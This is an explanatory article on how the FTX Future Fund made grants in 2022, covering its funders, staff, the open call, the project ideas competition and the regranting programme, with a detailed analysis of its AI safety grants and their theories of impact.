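# The FTX Future Fund's AI grantmaking in 2022 and what it asked applicants to show about impact

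## Who ran the Future Fund, who paid for it and what it wanted

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, failed. It awarded well over $100 million in that time. One of its main interests was AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm.

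### The donors and their ideas

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and paid for most of its charity. The Future Fund was the long-term future programme of the FTX Foundation, which already had other programmes. EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* lists a climate initiative from July 2021, a fellowship scheme from October 2021 in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, and FTX Community, for work on global poverty and animal welfare, from February 2022.

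Three other people made major contributions. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Caroline Ellison was co-chief executive of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm; Gary Wang was a co-founder of FTX and its chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh was FTX's head of engineering. All four donors held senior posts in the same two companies, so the fund in effect had one source of wealth. FTX also promised 1% of its trading fees to charity, but Fortune (2022) put the total from fees, customers' donations and FTX's matching programme at just over $24 million, less than a fifth of what the Future Fund had awarded by June. The large plans depended on personal fortunes, above all Bankman-Fried's, which at one point was more than $22 billion, according to an estimate cited in Kahn (2022), *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*.

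Bankman-Fried followed effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers and act on it. One of its ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to give the pay away. He said this was why he went into finance and later into cryptocurrency.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, developed within the same movement. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity could outweigh a great deal of good done today. On the day of the launch, Bankman-Fried tweeted of the "trillions of people who could live great lives" in a better world. Fortune (2022) gives two reasons why these ideas led effective altruists to focus on AI. They count a powerful AI whose goals conflict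 with humanity's among the threats to human survival, and many of them also think a safe one could help solve most other problems.

Nobody can wait to see whether a grant has improved the far future, so the funder has to judge its theory of impact, the steps by which the project is supposed to lead to a good outcome. For a summer course in AI safety, the steps might be that students learn the subject, some of them go into research, the research yields a safer way to build AI systems, companies adopt it, and a catastrophe becomes slightly less likely. A funder can check the first step within a year but may never be able to check the last. An applicant who sets out these steps to win a grant is writing an impact story. After its open call for applications, the fund wanted more detailed impact stories, and it considered asking applicants to write more concretely about how their work would raise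 the odds that humanity survives or flourishes "thousands of years from now".

### The team and its plan

Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan were with him at the start. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had earlier given Aschenbrenner an award from his grant programme, called Aschenbrenner "a driving force behind this" in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund*. Kahn describes MacAskill, an Oxford philosophy professor who co-founded effective altruism, as an adviser to the fund. Avital Balwit joined by the end of June.

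The team was very small for the sums involved and had no programme officers, the specialists foundations usually employ for their knowledge of one field. For AI, as for everything else, it relied on outside reviewers, colleagues at Open Philanthropy, and regrantors, outside people who recommended grants from budgets it gave them.

The team also had close ties to some of the organisations it funded. Kahn points to $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers, and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement. Together these grants made up more than a fifth of the money the fund had awarded by June. Such overlap is common where a few hundred people know one another, and does not prove favouritism. However, the fund mentioned no conflict-of-interest check in its account of the grants its own staff chose, though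 it said it screened regrantors' recommendations for such conflicts.

In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said that they would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding opportunities they found. Their list of areas of interest began with the safe development of AI, followed by catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Beckstead told a reader who asked that the order meant nothing and that the team disagreed internally about priorities, but that its interest in neglected threats to human survival, "such as AI and bio", was more robust than its interest in growth. Charities, companies and individuals could all apply for any amount. The team was especially keen on "massively scalable"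 projects, which it defined as projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively.

Its main goal for 2022, however, was to learn how to give money away. It wanted "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and it planned four:

- an open call, with a published list of project ideas to prompt applicants;
- regranting;
- large prizes for outputs that the team wanted to see;
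- recruiting founders for projects that the team wanted someone to start.

The fund wanted its tests to be "bold" because a small, cautious trial can fail without teaching much, since more money or less paperwork might have saved it. If a large, fast trial fails, the funder has good grounds for trying something entirely different. Beckstead and colleagues began with the decentralised methods, which they could test quickly and with little of their own time, and which might turn up projects they would otherwise miss. If those methods failed, they expected to move towards projects that the fund would design and staff itself.

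*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, lists what the team wanted to learn about each funding model, including how cost-effective it was, how much staff time it took per unit of benefit, how far it could grow, and whether it produced grants the team would not otherwise have known about. A funder can observe staff time and unfamiliar grants within months. For a longtermist, however, cost-effectiveness depends on whether the theory of impact is right, and in June the team was still building a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness. The tests could therefore show fairly soon how well a model distributed money, but it would take far longer to learn whether the money did any good, and the fund lasted only until November 2022.

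### Why the new money mattered

Only a few funders paid for AI safety work in early 2022. The largest was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund, which got part of its money from Open Philanthropy, made small grants, typically around $25,000 and often to individuals. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. A new fund with at least $100 million a year was large by comparison, even though it would split the money among many causes.

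It is less clear that the field was short of money. In a comment on the launch announcement, Keith Wynroe asked what the fund would add, since he had the impression that Open Philanthropy already had more money than good projects to spend it on. Beckstead agreed that the two funders had a very similar outlook and called the fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. He based his case for the fund on its new methods, which he hoped would launch projects that would not have happened otherwise, and he agreed with another reader that more grantmaking capacity would help in itself. On this account, the field lacked people who could find and vet projects, which fits the design of the tests.

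Later events suggest that money mattered too. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, FTX's collapse reduced the funding that people in effective altruism had expected for the coming years by an average of several hundred million dollars a year across all causes, not only AI safety. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had a funding gap of $450,000 a month.

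### How much went to AI

The June update gives the fullest public breakdown of the fund's spending. By then the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, already more than its minimum for the year. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, or 29% by count and 15% by value. The table splits these totals by channel, with percentages based on the update's rounded figures.

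| Channel | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI | AI value | AI share by count | AI share by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 36% | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $26M–27M | 15 | $5M | 22% | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 4% | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 29% | 15% |

(The update gives the open call's total as $26 million in one place and $27 million in another, and rounding explains why the AI values add up to $21 million.)

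AI had more grants than any other area but came third by value, behind effective altruism at $34 million and biological risk and recovery from catastrophe at $30 million. AI's share of the money was smaller than its share of the grants because the staff-led channel, which accounted for more than half the money, made only one AI grant. That channel's large grants went to other areas, such as $10 million to HelixNano, a company working on a Covid-19 vaccine. The average AI grant was about $260,000, against roughly $600,000 for everything else. AI received about a quarter of the money in the two decentralised channels combined.

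So Fortune's description of the fund as "focused on A.I. Safety" is an exaggeration, at least for its first four months. The 15% is probably a little lower than the share that reached people working on AI, though, because the fund put each grant under only one heading. The single staff-led AI grant was worth $5 million, so the $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure must have gone under another heading. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place.

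The fund's totals after June are less clear. Kahn reports that the fund said it had awarded $160 million as of 1 September. That suggests modest growth from June's $132 million, but the two figures may not cover the same things. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, interprets the fund's September pages as showing $160 million from the staff plus more than $50 million from regrantors. ChainCatcher is a weak source, but its reading is plausible because the fund published its grants and regrants on separate pages, and in June the open call and staff-led grants alone came to about $100 million, with about $25 million more likely to follow. By August the grants database showed roughly $32 million for AI safety, which would be 20% of the smaller total and 15% of the larger. All these figures are for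 awards, some of which the fund had not fully paid when it closed.

### The Anthropic stake

These totals do not include the investment that Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees made in Anthropic, an AI company that develops large models and also does safety research. They led its $580 million funding round in the spring of 2022. The whole round was 29 times the size of the Future Fund's AI awards up to June and more than four times its awards for all causes, so the stake cannot have been part of those awards.

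The Anthropic stake belonged to the commercial side of the business. Fortune (2022), using Crunchbase data that it warned were incomplete, counted 184 portfolio companies for Alameda, 48 for FTX Ventures, a $2 billion fund with Bankman-Fried as its only investor, and 21 for FTX itself. The Future Fund also bought shares in companies, including HelixNano, so the difference lies in which body held the money and on what grounds it spent it, not simply in whether the money was a gift or an investment. Bankman-Fried may well have cared about AI safety when he backed Anthropic, but the stake was a financial asset that his business group could sell for a profit, unlike a grant to a student or a university laboratory.

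### Timeline

- **July 2021:** The FTX Foundation launched its climate initiative.
- **28 February 2022:** The Future Fund opened, with the open call and a pilot of the regranting programme.
- **21 March 2022:** The open call closed, with more than 1,700 applications.
- **Early April 2022:** The fund expanded regranting from 20 people to more than 100.
- **June 2022:** Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of his wealth.
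- **1 July 2022:** The fund published its June update.
- **1 September 2022:** The fund's count of its awards stood at $160 million.
- **September 2022:** The fund announced the Worldview Prize, a competition for analysis that would change its stated probabilities about AI.
- **10 November 2022:** The fund's team resigned. Cryptonewz (2022) carried the news under that date; Kahn gives Friday, 11 November.
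- **11 November 2022:** FTX filed for bankruptcy.

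## The published project ideas and the open call for applications

The open call was the simplest of the four funding models the Future Fund planned to test. The team would announce what it wanted to fund, make applying quick and easy, and publicize the call on Twitter. To guide applicants, it published one web page on its broad areas of interest and another listing specific projects it hoped someone would start.

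### The areas of interest and the list of ideas

BitDegree's *FTX Announced $1 Billion Future Fund for Startup Projects* reported at the launch that there were ten areas. Besides the six named in the launch announcement, they were space governance, "values and reflective processes", "empowering exceptional people" and "research that can help us improve". The heading for institutions was "epistemic institutions", meaning the bodies and methods that help a society work out what is true, such as forecasting and expert surveys.

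On the same page, the team wrote that it wanted to help professionals, academics and students "step away from their current line of work" and work on problems that matter for the long-term future. It suggested fellowships, higher pay and money to release professors from teaching. A reader quoted the page under the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues.

The project ideas were more specific. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, reported more than 37 of them, including "demographic decline" and alternative voting systems. Each entry had a title, one or more areas of interest, and a short paragraph. In its sample entry, "Early detection center", the fund wrote that people learn of a new pathogen only after it has spread, and that earlier detection would give them more time to respond. Existing systems look almost exclusively for pathogens that scientists already know, so the fund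 wanted one that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and scan all the genetic material in them for anything dangerous.

That paragraph contains a short theory of impact, with a gap, a reason why filling it would help, and a product to fill it. It stops at "more time to respond", so the applicant had to work out who would act on the alarm and how much that would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

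### What the AI ideas assumed

Some of the AI entries dealt with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The fund thought that large prizes might help. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into such prizes in the autumn of 2022, quoted three of the problems that the fund had called prize-worthy on its project ideas page, which has since gone offline:

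- reverse-engineering the whole of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system that Google researchers built in 2014;
- near-perfect resistance to adversarial examples in computer vision, without any loss of average performance;
- the problem that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was working on at the time.

Engineers train a neural network rather than write its rules, so they cannot directly see how it reaches an answer. If researchers solved the GoogLeNet problem by explaining every part of that small network, they might learn to do the same with a large one, and could then look for dangerous aims in an advanced AI before anyone relied on it. This argument depends mostly on whether the method works for larger networks. GoogLeNet has a few million adjustable numbers and modern language models have billions, so a method that needs months of human attention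 for GoogLeNet may be useless for a language model.

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as slightly altered photographs. The hope was that techniques for making an image classifier hold up under attack would also make more powerful systems behave well in situations their developers had not foreseen. The condition about average performance matters because a company is unlikely to adopt a safety technique that makes its product worse. Even a complete solution would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved, since a system can be very hard to fool and still pursue the wrong goal.

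Redwood's project had a similar logic. Its researchers were trying to train a language model that would almost never continue a story in a way that injured a character. The fictional injuries stood in for failures that must never happen, and a method that made the injuries extremely rare might also work for real catastrophes.

The prize adds another chain of steps before any of these begins. In its study, Rethink Priorities described how a large, well-advertised prize would draw mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists to alignment, raise the field's standing, and increase the hours people spend on it. It also listed reasons to doubt each step. Outsiders might do worse work than the people already in the field, or there might be no questions they can usefully tackle. Large sums do not reliably bring prestige, and some of the newcomers might end up making AI more capable instead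 of safer.

Its numbers show how much such a case depends on guesswork. The author estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety so far, and 7 million hours on the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. An alignment prize that did reasonably well might draw a fortieth as many hours as the Millennium Prizes, or 175,000, which would add about 5% to the AI safety total. If the prize were $1 billion, the scale that the author says the Future Fund was floating at the time, each hour would cost about $5,700. If it were $100 million and drew the same number of hours, each would cost about $570.

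The estimate took about 16 hours, and the author warned that it was probably too generous because much of the Millennium Prizes' appeal comes from their prestige among mathematicians. It also assumes that someone wins, since an unclaimed prize costs little per hour of research. And it counts hours of research, which are only useful if they lead to solutions. The author therefore worried most about choosing a question that was hard and important, and for which outsiders could tell exactly what would count as an answer. The fund's examples mostly meet that last criterion, but alignment researchers disagreed about whether they were the important questions, and a prize could not settle that disagreement.

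The list probably also included AI-based cognitive aids, meaning software that helps people think better. Jan Brauner, who entered the fund's competition for new ideas, assumed that the fund already favoured them.

### The project ideas competition

The Future Fund (2022) announced that competition on the day it opened. The fund would pay $5,000 for each idea it added to its list, and more in exceptional cases. Entrants had one week, until 7 March. They could post their ideas as comments on the EA Forum, the main online forum of the effective altruism movement, or submit them through a form, and the fund asked them to copy the format of its own entries. It might pay only part of the prize for an idea that refined one already on the list, that several people proposed, or that its team would have to improve.

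The team received close to 1,000 ideas, about twice as many as it had expected. The announcement drew more than twice as many comments as any earlier post on the forum. In the Future Fund thread, readers asked for search tools and for comments to appear in random order with votes hidden, since few people would read to the bottom of such a long page.

The Future Fund chose six ideas from the competition for the list. It also gave Fin Moorhouse $5,000 for a collection of project ideas aimed at effective altruists. Another 15 entries received $1,000 each as honourable mentions. If each of the six earned the standard $5,000, the competition paid out $50,000 in total.

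Three of the six winning ideas were about AI, and each had a different route to impact.

Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation that would supply training data for any promising alignment project. Good data is expensive, so providing it would remove an obstacle for existing researchers and might draw others into the field. He hoped it would speed up alignment research, much as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, greatly sped up research on computer vision.

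**High-quality human data.** Elizabeth Barnes's idea was close to Carauleanu's, but she set out more of the steps by which it would help. Most proposals for aligning advanced AI need people to make careful judgements, such as whether a criticism of an argument is a good one. Existing suppliers did not fully meet this need, so some safety teams were managing their own contractors. A company that put quality ahead of cost would free up those researchers' time and let them test ideas faster. It could also practise for an emergency in which someone had to check a dangerous system's behaviour quickly. If good human data became easier to get, AI companies might also improve their products through better alignment instead of more computing power.

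The argument is weakest at that last step. Barnes expected AI companies to buy more and more of this data because it improves their models. A company selling the data could therefore speed up the development of powerful AI while helping to make it safer, and her argument holds only if the safety effect is larger.

Mark Xu wanted detailed, realistic stories about how the present turns into the future if technology develops along current trends. He thought they would help people feel, and not only understand in the abstract, that this might be the most important century, but he didn't say what people would do once they felt it.

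Beckstead noted that the fund would probably add only one of the two data ideas, or a mixture of both, so the competition produced about five new entries, or one for roughly every 200 submissions the team read. The team had expected five to ten. No idea seemed good enough to earn more than $5,000. The team already knew most of the ideas it liked, and valued the submissions for reminding it of ideas it had forgotten or for explaining them clearly. It found a submission far more useful when it described a specific approach and when there was a clear reason why ordinary businesses would not already provide the service.

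In the spring, the team was undecided about how often to repeat the exercise. By June, the Future Fund (2022) had concluded that the competition and the public forms for grant suggestions, prize suggestions and expressions of interest had given it "less useful information than we hoped", and it closed the forms.

### The application form

People who wanted funding rather than a prize applied through a Google form. The fund promised to ask for "the information that is needed and no more". An organisation could submit several proposals, and the fund said it would not publish applications. Beckstead told one reader that the fund would like shares in return if it paid a business to do something profitable.

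One question on the form asked how many dollars a year the project could "plausibly productively use at maximum scale down the road". A reader called nickk asked whether this meant the project's future revenue, the grant money it could put to good use, or the dollar value of its benefit to society. No reply appears under his comment. The fund defined massively scalable projects by how much they could spend, which suggests the question was about grant money.

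On that reading, the question measured how much money a project could absorb, which mattered to a fund with so much to give away. Only the word "productively" connected the answer to how much good the project would do, and an applicant could reach a high figure by imagining more staff and more cities. Applicants did not need big ambitions to win a grant. Of the 69 open-call grants, 55 were for less than $500,000, although a grant of that size can be the first stage of something much larger.

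The fund also asked founders of new organisations for a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, an American investor in very young companies. After a reader asked what counted as "new", Beckstead reworded the instruction on launch day so that it applied especially to organisations less than 12 months old. Such a video helps an investor judge founders who have no track record yet. It suits a start-up better than a university department, and the rest of the process also fitted universities badly.

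Comments on the Future Fund (2022) launch post describe several of the difficulties. Staff at one institution could not open the form because it allowed file uploads, which their security settings blocked. The fund suggested using a different Google account. Several universities asked for the foundation's address, legal name or charitable status, which they needed before they could submit anything. Beckstead supplied a postal address, but the University of California, Irvine, still could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. The university said it could not accept the fund's limit on overheads without proof.

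Overheads are the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs. The fund followed Open Philanthropy in allowing universities to charge no more than 10% on top of direct costs. Charles He, a commenter, wrote with 80% confidence that universities usually charge 25% to 40% or more, but often accept less when a donor has a published policy. On a grant of $1.5 million, a 10% charge leaves about $1.36 million for the project, while a 40% charge leaves about $1.07 million. The cap therefore left more of each grant for the work itself, but only at universities whose administrators could complete the paperwork in three weeks.

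### From 1,700 applications to 69 grants

More than 1,700 applications arrived by 21 March, and a first reviewer scored each one out of ten. The fund said in its June update that 43% scored at least 4, which meant the reviewer saw some chance of funding, and that it funded 9% of those. It thought applications scoring at least 6 deserved fairly close consideration. These made up about 20% of the total, and it funded 18% of them.

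If there were 1,700 applications, the 43% that scored 4 or higher come to about 731, and 9% of those is about 66 grants. The 20% that scored above 5 come to 340 applications, and 18% of those is about 61 grants. So about 390 applications scored 4 or 5, and about five of them received grants. The remaining three grants must have gone to applications that scored below 4.

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
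|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 or 5 | about 390 | about 5 | 1% |
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| All | about 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

The fund rounded its percentages, so the true figure for the middle band could be anywhere from almost none to about ten, but the pattern holds across that range. An applicant with a 4 or 5 had perhaps a 1 in 80 chance, compared with better than 1 in 6 for those with a 6 or more, even though the fund had described everything from 4 up as plausible.

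A large majority of the applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and the team rejected them quickly. It approved the clearest successes quickly too. Most of its effort went into what it called borderline cases, and it later said that it would want to spend less time on them. The table suggests that it could have done so by dropping every application that scored below 6 after the first reading. The fund would have lost about eight of its 69 grants and avoided about 390 further decisions on applications that its reviewers had called plausible. That would still have left some 280 applications that scored at least 6 and that the fund eventually rejected, and many of the long debates may have been about those.

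It is unclear whether the first reviewers were good at spotting the best projects, because their scores may have influenced the final decisions and nobody followed the rejected projects. A reader of the June update suggested two ways to find out. The fund could set a cut-off score and, some years later, compare projects just above it with projects just below it. The two groups would have been nearly equal in promise, so any later difference would be mostly the effect of the money. The fund could also approve some applications at random.

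The cut-off method would not have worked on the open call as it was run, because no single score separated successful applications from unsuccessful ones. A lottery among the borderline applications could have worked, and it would also have shortened the debates. Even then, the fund would have been comparing a few projects in very different fields, using only their early results.

The team had said it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days, which for 1,700 applications meant about 120 a day. It decided on a large majority within roughly two weeks and needed longer for about 200 (12%). These were more complex, arrived near the deadline, asked for more money or came from fields the team knew less well. By 21 April about 30 were still open. The speed caused problems for some applicants. One who had submitted two proposals received a rejection that did not say which one it was for,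 and another was still waiting for an answer in June.

Two days before the deadline, a reader called MatthiasSa had raised a more serious worry about speed. He argued that a small team judging many short proposals quickly may lean on applicants' reputations, so that people at famous universities or well-known effective altruist organisations do better than their ideas deserve. The fund later reported that most of the applications that interested it came from people already working in its areas, from effective altruists, or both. That fits his prediction, but it would also happen if those people better understood what the fund wanted, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

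### The AI grants and the Levine grant

Artificial intelligence accounted for 15 of the 69 grants and about $5 million. Biological risk had only one grant more but received about $12 million, almost half of the money. (Of the fund's two totals for the open call, $26 million and $27 million, the higher is probably the more accurate, since its breakdowns by area and by size of grant each add up to at least $27 million.)

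The largest AI grant the fund described from the open call was $1.5 million for Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment. It made up nearly a third of the AI money, and the other 14 AI grants averaged roughly $250,000.

Levine's grant, like the alignment prizes, was meant to bring mathematical talent to a field that had little of it. Unlike a prize, which pays only for a solution, a grant pays in advance, so the funder bears the risk that nothing comes of the research. The money also lets a professor take on students, some of whom may stay in the field whether or not his own research succeeds. The grant supported the kind of career change that the areas-of-interest page had invited. The fund named Levine's application as its notable AI example of a project it might otherwise not have considered funding. Outside biosecurity,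 it found fewer such projects than it had hoped.

### What the fund expected and what it got

The June update included a scorecard of six things that the team had wanted from the open call.

| What the fund hoped for | Its verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic founders from outside its networks start new projects | Worse than expected | Few such founders applied |
| Effective altruists send in ambitious proposals that it would not otherwise have considered | Somewhat better than expected | Several new and large proposals, including a $300,000 project to find gifted young students around the world |
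| People start massively scalable projects | Worse than expected | Very large requests, but few plans that began small and could grow |
| People take up projects from the ideas list | About as expected | The list did much to shape about four funded projects |
| The call turns up relevant projects that were new to the fund | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere | In AI, mainly Levine |
| All this takes little time | Worse than expected | About twice as long as hoped |

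The ideas list had modest results. The fund supported "a number" of applications that were close to entries on it, but credited the list with a major role in only two named cases and "a couple" of others. Neither named project was about AI. Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects expert views in many fields, grew out of an entry called "expert polling for everything". The other was a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc to predict trends in the charts of Our World in Data, a statistics website. Four projects from a list of more than 37 ideas may still be a reasonable result, since a list takes little work to write, but the list had no clear success in getting people to start AI safety projects.

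The fund was most disappointed by how few founders came forward. It had imagined that people from the technology industry who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to human survival, would start something if the fund explained what it wanted and made the money easy to get, but hardly any did.

A commenter on the update objected that the test could not have shown much either way. The call was open for three weeks, which may be enough for someone who already has a plan and knows the effective altruist world, but not for someone with a full-time job who has to come up with a project. Another reader, who had links to effective altruism and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, reported first hearing of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

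This objection is strong because it applies the fund's own reasoning. The team wanted its tests to be bold so that a failure would be conclusive. It offered plenty of money and asked for little paperwork, but it gave applicants little time, which was probably what outsiders needed most. The lack of new founders is therefore weak evidence that such people do not exist or do not want the money. A longer call would not have resolved the fund's other complaint, though, because it would have brought in more applications when the team was already struggling to read the ones it had.

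In June the fund judged that the open call had gone "somewhat worse than expected" overall, but that the return on its money and time was still reasonable. It thought its other activities, especially regranting, produced more than twice as much value per hour of its team's work. That comparison left out the time spent by the roughly 1,630 applicants who received nothing. If each had spent ten hours on a proposal, they would have spent more than 16,000 hours in total.

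The team decided not to hold another call in the next few months and to reconsider once it had more staff and a more efficient process. It considered spending less time on borderline cases, having outside contractors or regrantors do more of the reviewing, and asking applicants which other funders they had approached. Many proposals had also been too vague, so it considered asking for more concrete impact stories. In April, a reader named James Lucassen had suggested that the fund accept ideas all year and judge them in batches, which would have given newcomers more time than the three-week call did. The fund closed in November without holding a second call.

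## The regranting program and the AI work it paid for

The Future Fund's regranting programme relied on people outside the fund to find projects. Large funders miss good opportunities because they know a limited number of people. A researcher or student organiser may know someone who would change careers with a $30,000 grant but would never think to apply. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had produced 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants.

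### Choosing and paying the regrantors

When it launched the programme, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had already invited 21 regrantors and planned to add more in about a month. Anyone could ask to be considered or suggest someone else. The fund wanted people who knew its areas of interest, judged people and projects well, had varied contacts, and would actively help get things started. It tended to favour people without easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would receive no budget.

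In early April the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors. It also signed up grant recommenders (its June update gives both more than 50 and more than 60), who had no budget but could use a short form and get some deference from the staff. The fund assigned people to the two versions partly at random. It wanted to try more than one design, and it thought the randomness had also helped prevent quarrels over who got what.

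Regrantors' budgets at launch typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June the minimum was $100,000, and most budgets were close to that. The program's total was more than $100 million, or very roughly $1 million per regrantor, so the fund must either have given a few people far more than the rest or held back much of the money for renewals.

Regrantors came up with grants, dealt with recipients and checked the quality of the work almost entirely on their own, then sent recommendations to the fund. Staff screened each recommendation, usually within 72 hours, and arranged the payment. They looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and "community effects", presumably meaning a grant's effect on relations and expectations among people in the same field. At launch the fund also mentioned its charitable purpose and tax-exempt status. It did not assess whether each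 grant was the best available use of the money, but it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

The speed sometimes mattered. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose it over a law firm's offer that he had to answer soon. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Comparing that with the Future Fund's 72 hours exaggerates the difference, because the 72 hours began only after a regrantor had found and vetted the project.

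The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had seeded, and the fund topped up the budgets of regrantors whose work it wanted to see more of. Both rules gave regrantors a reason to choose projects the staff would like, although the fund valued the programme partly because it covered the staff's blind spots. Paying for volume and having budgets expire after six months also encouraged regrantors to spend quickly. The fund did not publish its pay rates, so it is hard to know how strong these incentives were.

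### Results to mid-June 2022

Regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. The expanded programme was then about ten weeks into its six months and had used less than a third of its money. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received new ones. If there were only slightly more than 100 regrantors, at most about 50 of them made all the grants, an average of more than three each.

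Most of the programme's grants were small and went to individuals, but most of the money went to organisations in large grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more came to $23 million, about three-quarters of the total. The 110 grants below $50,000 came to $2 million, or roughly $18,000 each.

The Future Fund described five of the eleven largest regrants in its June update. Those five totaled $9.5 million, and the fund's public list of regrants in late July included no others of that size. The other six must have totaled about $13.5 million, more than two-fifths of all the regranted money, but outsiders could not see who received them or what they were for.

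The fund was pleased with the program. It thought the regrants were about as good as its other grants and that few looked wasteful, though it was too early to tell. Screening caught a few harmful or inappropriate proposals, but the staff admitted that their caution might also have stopped some worthwhile ones. Founders with impressive records were starting new projects, but they had not yet done enough work on them for anyone to judge.

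Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even counting setup time. Regrants averaged about $185,000, compared with $390,000 for open-call grants, so staff must have spent less than a quarter as much time on each regrant. The fund saved some of that time by moving the work to the regrantors, whom it was paying. A reader asked whether the fund's comparison included the regrantors' time, and no answer appears in the discussion.

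### What the 80% figure measures

The fund estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants that its staff would probably have been happy to make without giving much weight to the regrantor's judgement. But it also said that by default it would not have known about a majority of the regrants. Staff could not have funded those projects without hearing of them, so the 80% figure does not show that delegation changed only a fifth of the spending. It shows how far the staff agreed with the regrantors once they knew about the projects.

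The estimate is also a share of dollars, so the largest grants dominate it. Eighty per cent of $31 million is about $25 million, and the eleven largest grants made up $23 million. If the staff liked all eleven, the estimate would hold even if they liked only about $2 million, or a quarter, of the remaining $8 million. It therefore doesn't show whether they agreed with most of the small grants.

The figure suggests that the programme's main contribution was finding projects. A fund that mainly needs leads could pay scouts to find them and let its own staff decide which to fund, which is close to how the grant recommenders worked. Discretionary budgets are worth having if they save staff time, attract better scouts, or fund good projects that staff would have rejected. About $6 million went to grants that staff would have rejected, and nobody has shown whether these turned out better or worse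 than the rest.

The fund could have learned something from its partial randomisation by comparing grants from people with budgets to grants from people without them, but the June update has no such comparison. The reader who had proposed a funding lottery also suggested a method economists use to study sentencing. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants get different sentences by chance and researchers can measure the effects. The method fits regranting poorly because regrantors chose their own grantees, so a generous regrantor and a cautious one would have funded different people. Comparing regrantors could have shown which kinds got better results, but not whether generosity itself made the difference.

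The 80% figure and the majority of unfamiliar projects don't show whether another funder would have paid for the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported Ought and AI Impacts, which both received AI regrants. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants over 16 months, averaging about $37,000, so a student who wanted a few months to learn about AI safety had somewhere else to apply. Regranting probably made more difference for people who would never have applied anywhere.

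### The AI regrants

The 60 AI regrants totalled about $11 million, just over half of the fund's AI money. The largest by far was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund did not say which heading Ought's grant came under, but AI is the only one that fits comfortably. Regrants under the obvious alternative, "epistemic institutions", totalled $4 million, less than Ought's grant. If Ought's grant was under AI, the other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

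The fund's published descriptions cover about 20 of the 60. These are some of the larger or more distinctive ones:

| Recipient or project | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M | Building Elicit |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research, teaching and policy work on AI risk |
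| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | A quantitative model of AI risks and ways to reduce them |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of AI experts |
| Inverse scaling prize | $250,000 | A contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse |
| MineRL BASALT | $155,000 | A contest on training AI with human feedback in the game Minecraft |
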